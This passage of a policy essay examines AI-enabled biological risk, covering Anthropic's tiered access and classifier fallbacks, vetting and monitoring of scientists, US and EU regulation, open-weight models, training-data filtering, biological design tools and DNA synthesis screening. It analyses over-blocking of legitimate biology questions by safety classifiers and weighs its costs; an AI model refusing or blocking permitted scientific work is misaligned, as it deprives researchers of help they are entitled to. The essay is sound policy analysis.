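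Fifteen eight-hour working days is 120 hours, so the teams worked more than seven times as fast as the graders thought they could have alone. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model made subtle but widespread errors of judgement, such as overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work. These results support the decision on CB-2, because judgement of this kind is a large part of what a rare expert contributes. The estimates of time saved are weaker evidence, since they come from graders and participants rather than a control group.

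Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not cross CB-2, but he complains that Anthropic has not said what result would have changed its mind. Each new model scores a little higher, and each time the company decides that the score is not high enough to cross the threshold. He expects that with some future model, someone will find a way around the weaknesses that now limit these systems, and he is not convinced that the tests will reveal this in advance.

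This is a serious objection, because a test measures only what a model can do with the methods the testers thought of. A model may become more capable within months of its release, without any change to its parameters, because users find a better way to organise its work or connect it to a better tool. A developer can repeat the tests, but by then people are already using the model.

gentic.news argues that a single threshold set at the most dangerous ability makes companies more likely to conclude that a model hasn't crossed it, because a company that requires convincing evidence of danger will treat an ambiguous result as reassuring. With earlier warning levels, a company would instead have to act once a model passed a lower score, unless it could show that the model was safe. Google DeepMind already does something similar, with alert levels below its threshold.

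Anthropic's practice is more cautious than its thresholds require. gentic.news reports that the company gave Mythos 5 protections suited to both thresholds, although it had concluded that the model did not reach CB-2. These protections limit the damage if that conclusion is wrong. However, they work better against misuse by the general public than by vetted scientists, who use the same model with looser safeguards and are also the most able to exploit a sudden jump in its capabilities.

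### One model with two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, so anyone can use it, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical or cybersecurity work can apply for Mythos. Fable and Mythos cost the same, so the only extra requirement for Mythos is approval.

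When a Fable user asks about something the classifier treats as risky, the system passes the question to a less capable model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. In August 2026 that model was Claude Opus 5, and the subjects that triggered a fallback included virology, toxicology and molecular design, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A student who asked how vaccines work would normally get an answer from Fable, while a chemist designing a drug would get one from Opus 5.

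Biologists apply for fuller access through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that allow more biology. Access was narrower in August, when the company's *Expanding support for scientists* said that researchers in biology and chemistry could use only Opus-class models, and that Anthropic was working with the US government to set up access to Mythos-class models. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) described the programme as invite-only in September, but by November Anthropic was inviting organisations to apply.

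Approved users are also monitored. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to check for misuse. That may worry a drug company whose prompts contain unpublished molecules. Anthropic is developing a system that would run the checks automatically on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Until it is ready, some cybersecurity customers can keep an existing exemption from data storage, but Anthropic lists no such exemption for life scientists.

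How much a researcher gains from Mythos depends on the work. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, and attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The gap is small, perhaps because few of the tasks involve sensitive biology. For designing proteins that bind to a target, Anthropic reports a score for Mythos 5.2 (85.1%) but not for Fable 5.2. Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. On this task, then, a researcher approved to use Opus with looser safeguards would lose little by not having Mythos, so that approval matters more than having the newest model.

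### What OpenAI and Google offer researchers

OpenAI also has more than one level of access. Organisations can apply to use its main models for biology, as set out in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. For its models with the strongest biology skills, OpenAI directs researchers to a separate offering, GPT-Rosalind.

OpenAI requires applicants to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply on their organisation's behalf, and their research must fit the organisation's mission. Approved uses include vaccine development, public health and supervised teaching. OpenAI also asks about channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person who oversees access. The organisation must report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours, and OpenAI can suspend its access at any time without a refund.

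These conditions are sensible, and most resemble what a careful institution already does when it handles dangerous pathogens. But much of the application consists of the applicant's statements about itself. OpenAI can check fairly easily that a university exists and employs a particular professor, whereas it is hard for an outsider to check how well the university supervises her laboratory.

The conditions also favour large institutions. A pharmaceutical company has staff who deal with insider threats, while a four-person start-up or an underfunded public-health laboratory may have no such staff. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a further arrangement that is limited to "select institutions" that already have service agreements with the company. If access works like this everywhere, the scientists with the least funding will also have the weakest tools, even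 when they study the outbreaks most likely to affect their own countries.

In February 2025, Google invited research organisations to apply for early access to its AI co-scientist, which uses Gemini models to propose hypotheses and research plans. Google wanted to test a new product with qualified users, so the programme is not closely comparable to the vetting that Anthropic and OpenAI now do for sensitive biology.

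### Watching what approved users do

Vetting reduces the number of people who can use a model's most sensitive abilities, but it works worst against insiders. Someone with a doctorate, a university post and a plausible project will pass most checks. Companies therefore also need to monitor how people use the model after approval.

In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). The five cases it described do not establish that anyone was building a weapon, since research on defence can look much the same from the outside. But the users were scientists, the people managed access is meant to serve, whereas much of the research on uplift has focused on novices.

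Céline Gounder, a physician and writer, points out in *Anthropic report* (2026) that Anthropic acted voluntarily in these cases, and that no legal safeguard would have protected the public if it had chosen not to. Another company with the same evidence could have done nothing. A user whom one company blocks can also switch to another, and a private company has little ability to find out whether a suspicious project is innocent, because it can't search a laboratory or question a supervisor.

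Monitoring also raises confidentiality concerns for honest users, since scientists often work with unpublished results, patient data and ideas that would interest competitors. Automated checks that leave the data with the user would ease this problem, though they may give the company less to examine when something looks wrong.

### What the safeguards cost legitimate science

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions. The consultants Dennis, Harwood and Smith (2026), in *First Take*, warned technology chiefs in the life sciences to expect "widespread lockouts". The blocking became a running joke, and Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that harmless requests sometimes stopped a user's session mid-task.

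Anthropic says it knew this would frustrate people. The alternative was to hold the model back from everyone for weeks or months while it improved the classifier, so programmers and lawyers would have waited because of a problem in biology. The company also says its tests showed Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities unavailable anywhere else. No published laboratory trial supports a claim that strong, and it comes from the model's own developer. But if the claim is even partly right, it was reasonable to irritate users for a few weeks.

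In August, Anthropic consulted experts inside and outside the company, rewrote the rules that teach the classifier what to block, and retrained it. Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and coursework now mostly get through, and doctors can get more help with clinical work. The change did not help professional virologists or drug developers, because Anthropic still classed their work as dual-use.

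The 85% is a reduction from a very high starting point, and we can't work out the rate of wrongful blocking from it. A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why even a good classifier mostly blocks harmless questions. Suppose people ask a million biology questions, and ten come from someone planning harm. A classifier that catches 90% of the harmful questions and wrongly blocks 5% of the others will stop nine harmful questions and about 50,000 harmless ones. If false alarms fall by 85% and it still catches nine harmful questions, it will block about 7,500 harmless ones, or more than 800 for each harmful question it blocks.

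Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of a false alarm. If each one wastes $20 of someone's time, the improved classifier costs $150,000, or about $17,000 for each harmful question it stops. Righetti's comparison of deaths with money implies a value of about $8 million per life. At that rate, the classifier is worth its cost if stopping one harmful question has at least a 1-in-500 chance of saving a life. With the original 50,000 false alarms, the chance would have to be at least about 1 in 75.

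This calculation leaves out important harms and benefits. A filter that delays a vaccine may lead to deaths as well as financial losses, but preventing one person from getting help starting an epidemic could save many lives. Someone whose question is refused can also rephrase it or try another company's model, so blocking the question doesn't necessarily stop the project. The calculation does show that a filter can be reasonable even if it raises many false alarms, and that making it more precise is very valuable.

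Evidence from use suggests safeguards may hinder users only modestly on average. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, most participants with AI had no apparent difficulty with safeguards, although they used older models with different filters. A fallback also disrupts users less than a refusal, because they still get an answer from a capable model.

However, the average doesn't show which users the filter affects most. A cardiologist may never notice it, while a virologist may run into it every day, and virologists do much of the work that protects people from epidemics. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. Anthropic gives the examples of live vaccines, which scientists can make only by growing the pathogen they want to protect against, and captopril, a blood pressure drug that came from research on toxic parts of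 snake venom. A filter based only on a question's subject can't distinguish such research from harmful work.

Fallbacks also change which model produces an answer, so a second laboratory may not be able to repeat an analysis that came partly from Fable and partly from Opus. IntuitionLabs advises researchers to record the exact model, the time and any fallback, and to rerun analyses that matter. Good laboratories already keep such records for their instruments, but this is extra work that physicists mostly don't have to do.

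Managed access is the best answer to these complaints if it is fast and open to small laboratories. The filter can stay strict for anonymous users if a virologist can prove who she is and get past it within days. If approval takes months or goes only to famous institutions, the filter will still hold up legitimate research. To judge these programmes, it would help to know the number of applicants, the share approved and the time each decision took, broken down by country and type of institution.

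### Who should decide?

At present the developer makes most decisions about access. It knows the model best, can run tests with the safeguards off, and can change a classifier in weeks. But it also has a financial incentive to block too little, because blocking too much loses customers to rivals, while the public would bear most of the harm from misuse.

A company can also rewrite its own rules. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the company's safety policy. It often makes sense to revise a threshold, because the first definitions of these abilities were vague and the science has moved on. But a threshold protects the public less if the company bound by it can change it when a model is close to reaching it.

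Outside evaluators can reduce this conflict of interest. METR, for example, tested Mythos 5.1's ability to speed up AI research, and its findings agreed with Anthropic's. Testing biology skills requires different evaluators, who have expertise in virology and permission to ask questions that the public model would refuse. Companies often control what outside evaluators may examine, so an outside test helps most when someone other than the developer can require it.

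The EU's AI Act comes closest to this. It puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it presumes to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice, which companies can sign to help show compliance, includes biological weapons among the risks to assess. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate a model itself, restrict or withdraw it from the European market, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act sets no level of biological ability above which a company must withhold a model or vet its users.

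American states have relied more on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with biological weapons. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow its own framework. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

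So thresholds are no longer purely voluntary for companies covered by California's law. The state can hold a company to its published promises, and the company must explain any material changes to them. But companies still write the promises themselves, so a vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one. The law also doesn't settle what a scientist can do if a company wrongly denies her access, and OpenAI keeps the right to suspend access "in its sole discretion".

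In June 2026, the US federal government went from asking AI developers to cooperate to ordering one to restrict access. An executive order on 2 June invited developers to share their most advanced models with the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. On 12 June, days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department used its export powers to order the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals. The order covered citizens of allied countries and even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic could not easily separate users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

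The government was worried about hacking, not biology. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the concern was a possible way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

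Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* records that the department lifted the restriction on 30 June. Under the terms reported by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the department could bring the restrictions back if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. OpenAI had meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, and its head, Sam Altman, said publicly that he did not think the process was the best one.

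The episode is good evidence that a government can get a hosted model withdrawn within days, which is the main safety advantage of hosting. But it gives little reason to think the government knew when to do so. The Commerce Department published no test that the models had failed, and its order restricted people by nationality rather than intent. Applied to biology, that rule would stop a vaccine researcher in Paris but not an American insider with bad intentions.

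It would also make other countries reluctant to depend on American models. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called the US government's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and took it as a reason for Europe to develop its own AI. Britain has more at stake than most countries because OpenAI and Anthropic have promised scientists at its new AI Biosecurity Lab trusted access to their models. A similar order covering those models would cut off most of these scientists, however carefully the companies had vetted them.

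## Can open-weight models and biological design tools be governed?

Policy can govern open-weight models and biological design tools only partly, and mostly before release. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can monitor every copy or take the copies back. The important decisions are therefore what to leave out of training, how to test the model, and whether to publish the weights at all. A small number of biological design tools deserve the same care. A general ban on open models would greatly hinder science and stop few attackers, who could download a model from another country.

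### What changes when the weights are public

In June 2026 the US government got Claude Fable 5 switched off within days, but no order could do that to an open-weight model. Its developer doesn't know who is running it, can't close anyone's account, and can't make users install a corrected version. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete their copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a significant barrier for casual malicious users, but a determined person can find another copy. People with the right skills can also remove the model's safeguards and share the altered version.

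The model a developer tests may therefore differ from the one a malicious user runs. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) propose judging an open-weight model by the most dangerous version that a skilled and well-funded group could make from it. By that standard, an open-weight model would reach a capability threshold sooner than an equally capable hosted model, whose developer can still monitor it. The proposal comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models and would have to meet the stricter standard itself.

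OpenAI ran a similar test in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss, its first open-weight models since 2019. It reported that even versions altered for harmful use stayed below its High threshold. Few developers run such tests, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), and researchers don't yet know how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

A developer that is unsure about a model has good reason to delay an open release, because the release can't be undone, while delaying a harmless model only deprives the public of a few months of use. In August 2026, Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, citing dual-use risks. It first let vetted security partners evaluate the model, then offered hosted access more widely, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Releasing a model in stages helps only if the company is willing to stop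 when an early stage goes badly.

### How far open-weight models trail

In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public hosted models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag as the number of days since a public hosted model first reached the open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

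Three months looks low compared with other estimates. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its index. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, gives four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The private tests are probably a better guide to practical ability, because developers can train for public tests, deliberately or not.

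None of these figures is specific to biology, and a model can be excellent at programming while knowing little virology. Still, it is concerning that by December Kimi K3.1 Pro had a higher general score than Fable 5, which Anthropic judged able to give significant help with known chemical or biological weapons. Moonshot or outside testers could use existing benchmarks to check whether Kimi K3.1 Pro also matches Fable 5 in biology.

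The lag limits what a policy can achieve by restricting only hosted models. Suppose a developer blocks a dangerous ability on the day its hosted model gains it, and an open-weight model offers the same ability four months later. The restriction keeps the ability from the public for those four months, or about 7% of a five-year period. With a ten-month lag, the figure is about 17%.

The best hosted models also keep improving, so restrictions on them always cover the newest few months of progress. This helps against dangers that come only from the very best models, such as help with novel weapons. It is much less useful against help with known weapons, because the ability required stays roughly fixed and open-weight models eventually reach it. The two thresholds that Anthropic and OpenAI use, the lower for known weapons and the higher for novel ones, therefore need different policies. Restrictions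 on hosted models can protect against the higher danger for as long as open-weight models trail, but they can only delay the lower one.

A delay protects people more if defenders use it. Three months is long enough to repair a lot of software, which is why Anthropic gave some organisations early access to Mythos. Developing and testing a vaccine takes longer, and building a national disease-surveillance system takes longer still, so the same delay gives less protection in biology than in cybersecurity.

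The largest open-weight models are also inconvenient to run, which gives some protection. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a model in the three-trillion-parameter class. At one byte per parameter, it would need about three terabytes of memory, nearly 200 times what a 16-gigabyte laptop has. Most people who want to use it will have to rent computers or go through a company that hosts it. Righetti estimates that most would-be attackers would give up within months, so even modest obstacles could stop some of them. But smaller models keep improving, and a laptop may eventually run one as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

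### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can omit hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it, whereas teaching a finished model to refuse leaves the knowledge in place. This difference matters a lot for open-weight models, because the safeguard has to keep working after other people have the weights.

Published tests on language models are encouraging. Tse and colleagues cite studies, including one from 2025 by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, in which models trained on filtered data resisted harmful retraining far better than models with safeguards added later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the advantage at about tenfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* also rates filtering as more robust than the alternatives, but calls the technical protections for open-weight models immature overall.

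It is less clear what useful abilities a model loses through filtering. Tse and colleagues report no loss on unrelated tasks, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that filtering may reduce beneficial abilities. They can both be right, because a model that has read nothing about dangerous viruses can still write good code and explain photosynthesis, but it will be worse at helping someone develop a vaccine against one of them.

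Filtering training data also affects a model's knowledge more than its reasoning, so a capable model may still effectively use information it gets later. Researchers have not worked out which training material produces which ability, so a developer may have to remove a great deal to be safe, and may not find out until after release that it removed too little.

Moonshot's experience with hacking shows how hard it can be to remove a dangerous skill from an open-weight model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training before publishing the weights. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the new one gained 48 points instead of 57.5, and the removal eliminated about a sixth of the improvement.

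This is probably because hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Some dangerous biological capabilities may be easier to remove, because they depend on facts about particular pathogens that few other users need. Others depend on laboratory troubleshooting, which every biologist needs, so the result could be similar to Moonshot's. In either case, a regulator would learn little about how dangerous a model is from a company's statement that it excluded dangerous data, and would need the model's score on tests of dangerous capabilities after the exclusion.

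The developers of Evo 2 applied the same idea to a design tool. They trained the model on about nine trillion DNA base pairs from all domains of life, but left out viruses known to infect humans. Chan and colleagues cite later work in which researchers partly restored the missing ability, with modest results, even though a genome model learns only from sequences and can't pick up the missing facts from a textbook, as a language model might. They conclude that exclusion is not enough by itself. It still makes misuse harder, but it also makes the model less useful to people who study human viruses for legitimate reasons.

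### Which design tools are the riskiest?

Exclusion matters more for design tools than for chatbots because design tools can't refuse requests. Chan and colleagues point out that a genome or protein model processes sequences and has no information about the user's intent, so the training that teaches Claude to decline a request has no real equivalent. Safeguards have to come from outside the model, and somebody has to decide which tools need them first.

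The main attempt is the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published in 2025. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, explains the method. The researchers sorted tools into eight categories, among them protein engineering, vaccine design and laboratory automation, and selected 57 of the most advanced for close assessment. They rated each one for abilities relevant to misuse and for its maturity and availability, and combined the ratings into one score. (Zakaria gives the number of tools in the original search as 1,131, slightly more than the 1,107 that Chan and colleagues cite.)

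| Rating | Number of tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Red: action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: consider action case by case | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action | 29 | 51% |

Eight of the 13 riskiest tools (61.5%) were fully open, and 47 of all 57 tools had at least one open component. Chan and colleagues also report that the index found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easily people could get it. Developers apparently took no more care with the more dangerous tools, probably because academic scientists normally publish everything, which is usually admirable.

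The ratings are judgements about what a tool might allow, and nobody has run a trial to see what people can do with the 13 rated red. Availability seems to count towards the combined score, which would make open tools more likely to be rated red. A sample of 57 tools may also be too small to reveal a weak correlation. The 23% applies only to tools chosen for being advanced, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of all biological AI is dangerous.

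The list also goes out of date quickly, since most of the 57 tools were less than 18 months old when the researchers assessed them. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a planned replacement that will keep assessing new tools. RAND will publish summaries and share the details with trusted governments. It also plans a calculator that developers can use to estimate their own tool's risk before they release it. That could be more useful than the ratings, because developers would have the estimate while they can still change their plans.

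Laws written for chatbots may not cover biological design tools at all. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* questions the use of training compute to decide which tools need oversight. Training compute is the number of operations used to train a model. It predicts chatbots' abilities fairly well, but whether it does so for biological tools is an open question, and a small model with the right data may be more dangerous than a larger one. A compute threshold can also miss open-weight chatbots. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, a leading open-weight model of January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a little over half the level at which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model needs extra oversight.

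### Managed access to tools and data

NTI has proposed a framework for managed access to biological AI tools, in which access depends on a tool's risk level and users are checked for legitimacy. Anyone could download a low-risk tool. For a riskier one, the developer might require users to register or might review each download request. The most sensitive tools would stay on a server, where approved researchers could use them without downloading them. NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* places these arrangements on a continuum between open and closed software. Developers can combine them with technical protections built into the tools.

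Keeping a tool on the developer's server makes the biggest difference. A researcher who downloads a tool with permission can lose it, share it or have it stolen, and then it is as public as one released openly. Chan and colleagues consider access control the most consequential safeguard because monitoring and later corrections work only if the developer still controls the tool.

OpenAI and Anthropic can afford to vet thousands of users, but a university group of five people can't. If a rule required such groups to host their tools and check every applicant, many would ignore it or stop releasing their tools. A research funder could instead pay for one shared service that hosted the riskiest tools from many groups and checked each user once.

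Policy can also cover biological data. The Belfer Center describes the risk as the product of several layers, including biological datasets, AI models and biotechnology manufacturing. In August 2026, RAND included protecting sensitive datasets among its nine strategies for preventing AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026). Controls on data would also make it more effective to exclude material from a model's training, because that material would be harder to find elsewhere.

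A tiered system for data could work much like the one for tools. Nearly all biological data would stay open, including the genomes of most organisms. A narrow class, such as detailed new measurements of what makes a dangerous pathogen more harmful, would go only to approved researchers. These researchers could analyze the most sensitive of that data on a secure computer and take away only the results.

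Much of the worrying material is already public, and deleting it from one archive would not remove the copies, so controls on old data would inconvenience honest scientists for little gain. New data are easier to control because nobody has copied them yet and their funder can attach conditions. Those conditions would also cover purely in silico research, which the current US policy on dangerous research exempts.

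### The case for openness

Open release has large benefits for science, and the first is that other people can check the work. A company can retire a hosted model or change its filters, so a laboratory may be unable to repeat its own analysis a year later. Weights stored on the laboratory's own disk don't change. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can reproduce the training without the data and the code. The weights alone are still enough to rerun a result, look for bias, and test a developer's claims.

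Poorer laboratories gain the most from open-weight models. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and managed access tends to favour institutions with compliance staff. Laboratories can use an open-weight model without applying for access. A hospital can run it without sending patient records abroad, and researchers can adapt it to a language or disease that no large company is interested in. The very largest models are an exception, because many of these laboratories can't afford the hardware to run them.

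Defenders need openness as well. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) describes a way to search mixed genetic samples for signs of danger using Evo 2's internal workings, which outsiders can study because the model is open. The researchers nevertheless share their own code and data only after reviewing each request. Policymakers could reasonably conclude, as the researchers did, that some of what is built with an open model should not be public.

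If only hosted models are any good, the power to decide who gets to do advanced science rests with a few companies and the governments that can give them orders. In June 2026, foreign researchers lost access to two leading models overnight for reasons that had nothing to do with their conduct. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model in this way, which makes it dependable as well as dangerous.

Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that these benefits may outweigh the added risk. They omit that the report says this only about models that aren't capable enough to be dangerous, so it doesn't settle the question for models that are. These benefits also rarely depend on a model's most dangerous abilities. A clinic that adapts a model to summarise notes in Swahili loses nothing if the model can provide little information about weaponising a virus, although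 a virologist might lose something.

### Which restrictions survive these objections?

A ban on open weights above some general level of ability would take away all of these benefits, including from people who never touch biology, and it would not work if only one country adopted it. An American ban in late 2026 would have stopped Amazon Ergo but left Kimi K3.1 Pro, a better model, available. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions on open weights, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts. That conclusion needs to be reconsidered, because models have become far more capable since and now give novices much more help with work done at a computer. The agency's recommendation to build the capacity to monitor these models and to act as they improved has held up well.

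Testing before release is still workable for open-weight models. A developer of a leading open-weight model should have to measure the biological abilities of the most dangerous version that others could plausibly make from it, and publish a summary. Users lose nothing if the result is good. Even a full laboratory trial with novices, at the 2025 price of $1.9 million, would add less than 4% to a $50 million training budget. The delay would hurt developers more than the expense, because a trial takes months and a delay of that length matters when they are competing with each other. It therefore makes sense to reserve such trials for models whose benchmark scores are already worrying. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) suggests that developers now have little incentive to be open about how they manage these risks, which is a good reason to require publication.

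If the result is bad, the developer should withhold the weights and offer the model as a hosted service. The Centre for Future Generations agrees and wants release decisions to rest on concrete, testable criteria. Choosing the baseline is the difficult part. Many researchers favour "marginal risk", the danger a release adds to what people can already get. That is sensible, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally capable one is free to download. But the baseline should be what an attacker can actually use. Fable 5 may contain a great deal of virology knowledge, but it blocks most of the relevant questions, so an open-weight model with the same knowledge would add more risk than a comparison of test scores suggests.

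Judging releases only by their marginal risk can also hide a large increase over time. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 7% over the one before, each step looks tolerable, but together they nearly double the risk. A regulator can avoid this by also comparing each release with a fixed baseline, such as the models available in 2025.

Companies that host other developers' open-weight models are another good target for regulation. They can see how people use the models and can close accounts, much as Anthropic can with Claude. Tse and colleagues identify hosting platforms and companies that build on open models as the main remaining places for identity checks and monitoring. Few people can run a three-trillion-parameter model themselves, so rules for these hosts would cover many users while leaving the weights free to download. The rules would not stop an organised group with its own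 hardware.

For design tools, the restrictions should be narrower still. The Frontier Model Forum counts everything from large biological models to specialised analytical programs as biological tools, including a model that suggested a promising new route to cancer therapies. Restricting the whole category would slow such work for no good reason, whereas a rule limited to tools like the 13 in the red group would affect few scientists. Eight of those 13 are already fully open and will stay so, but developers have not yet released their successors, which will probably be more capable.

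All of this works better if Chinese developers take part, since they publish the strongest open-weight models. Moonshot voluntarily removed the cyberattack material, and Z.AI staged the release of GLM-5.3 without any American or European law requiring it. Both companies have commercial reasons to keep their models from being used in an attack. A common testing standard that such companies helped to write would protect people in the United States and Europe better than a strict law that applied only within their borders.

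## Does screening of synthetic DNA orders work?

Screening probably works well enough to justify its modest cost, but only at suppliers that do it properly, and few countries require them to. From October 2027, the United States will require federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that meet screening standards. The government will check that suppliers comply, whereas earlier policy let them certify their own compliance. The new rule does not cover private buyers, and Congress has not passed a law that does.

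### Why the order is a good place to check

Former US Army secretary Christine Wormuth calls the purchase of synthetic DNA the point "where digital ideas become physical reality". Screening at that point applies even when the buyer has used an open-weight model, a stolen model or a biological design tool.

A DNA supplier also has better information than an AI company. The supplier has an exact sequence, a paying customer and a delivery address, while the AI company sees a conversation whose purpose may be unclear. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that the funder Sentinel Bio reviewed more than 200 other physical control points and then decided to put more effort into screening.

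Screening covers only one route to a pathogen, though. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it from scratch, according to Wang (王, 2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese report on coverage in the journal *Science*. It also takes much more work to turn the right DNA into a working pathogen. Sceptics made both points when the US government first issued guidance in 2010, and both are still true.

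### What a supplier checks

Screening software compares each order with databases of known sequences and flags anything that resembles a sequence of concern. A flagged order may be harmless, because harmless organisms share a good deal of DNA with harmful ones. Under the protocol of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group, an expert then reviews the match and accepts the order, accepts it subject to more checks on the customer, or rejects it.

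The supplier also checks the customer. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) finds that guidance issued in 2024 and 2025 agreed on five practices. Suppliers should verify every customer's identity and apply stricter checks to orders that contain sequences of concern. For those orders, they should also verify that both the customer and the intended use are legitimate. The fifth practice is to extend the checks to resellers and anyone else who passes the material on.

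Under these principles, a student who orders a harmless bacterial gene only has to show who she is, while a vaccine laboratory that orders part of a dangerous virus also has to show that it is a real laboratory with a reason to order the sequence. Carter and colleagues tried to turn the principles into standard forms and found that suppliers still lack clear answers about how much evidence is enough. Suppliers can easily assess a university virologist with a long list of publications, but they have difficulty with a new company that has none, as many honest biotechnology companies do when they start out.

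If the supplier can't settle its doubts, it should refuse the order and, where appropriate, report it. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* describes a division of labour in which suppliers detect suspicious orders and governments investigate whether a bad actor is behind them. But a supplier that reports a customer may lose that customer's trust, and perhaps other customers' too, so it has a commercial reason to give people the benefit of the doubt.

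Finally, the supplier keeps records, which help investigators trace an order long after delivery. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) explains that the usual American retention period is eight years because prosecutors have that long to charge someone with possessing a biological agent without a peaceful purpose.

Customers worry about confidentiality because the sequence they order may be their company's most valuable asset. SecureDNA, a free screening system that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, encrypts both the order and the database before comparing them. This keeps the customer's design private and prevents anyone from reading the database as a list of dangerous sequences.

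### From voluntary checks to the 2024 framework

American companies began screening before their government asked them to. Blue Heron Biotech, one of the first, agreed to test early screening software after the anthrax letters of 2001. In 2002, scientists in New York State announced they had made poliovirus from synthetic genetic material, and one of them described the work as a warning. In 2006, the *Guardian* reported that it had bought a small fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that had not vetted the order adequately.

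Companies disagreed about how much checking they could afford. In 2009 two large manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed automatically comparing orders with a fixed list of sequences. This would have been faster and cheaper than paying experts to review matches, but critics thought it less thorough, and the two companies dropped the idea within months. That November they helped found the IGSC, whose protocol kept expert review.

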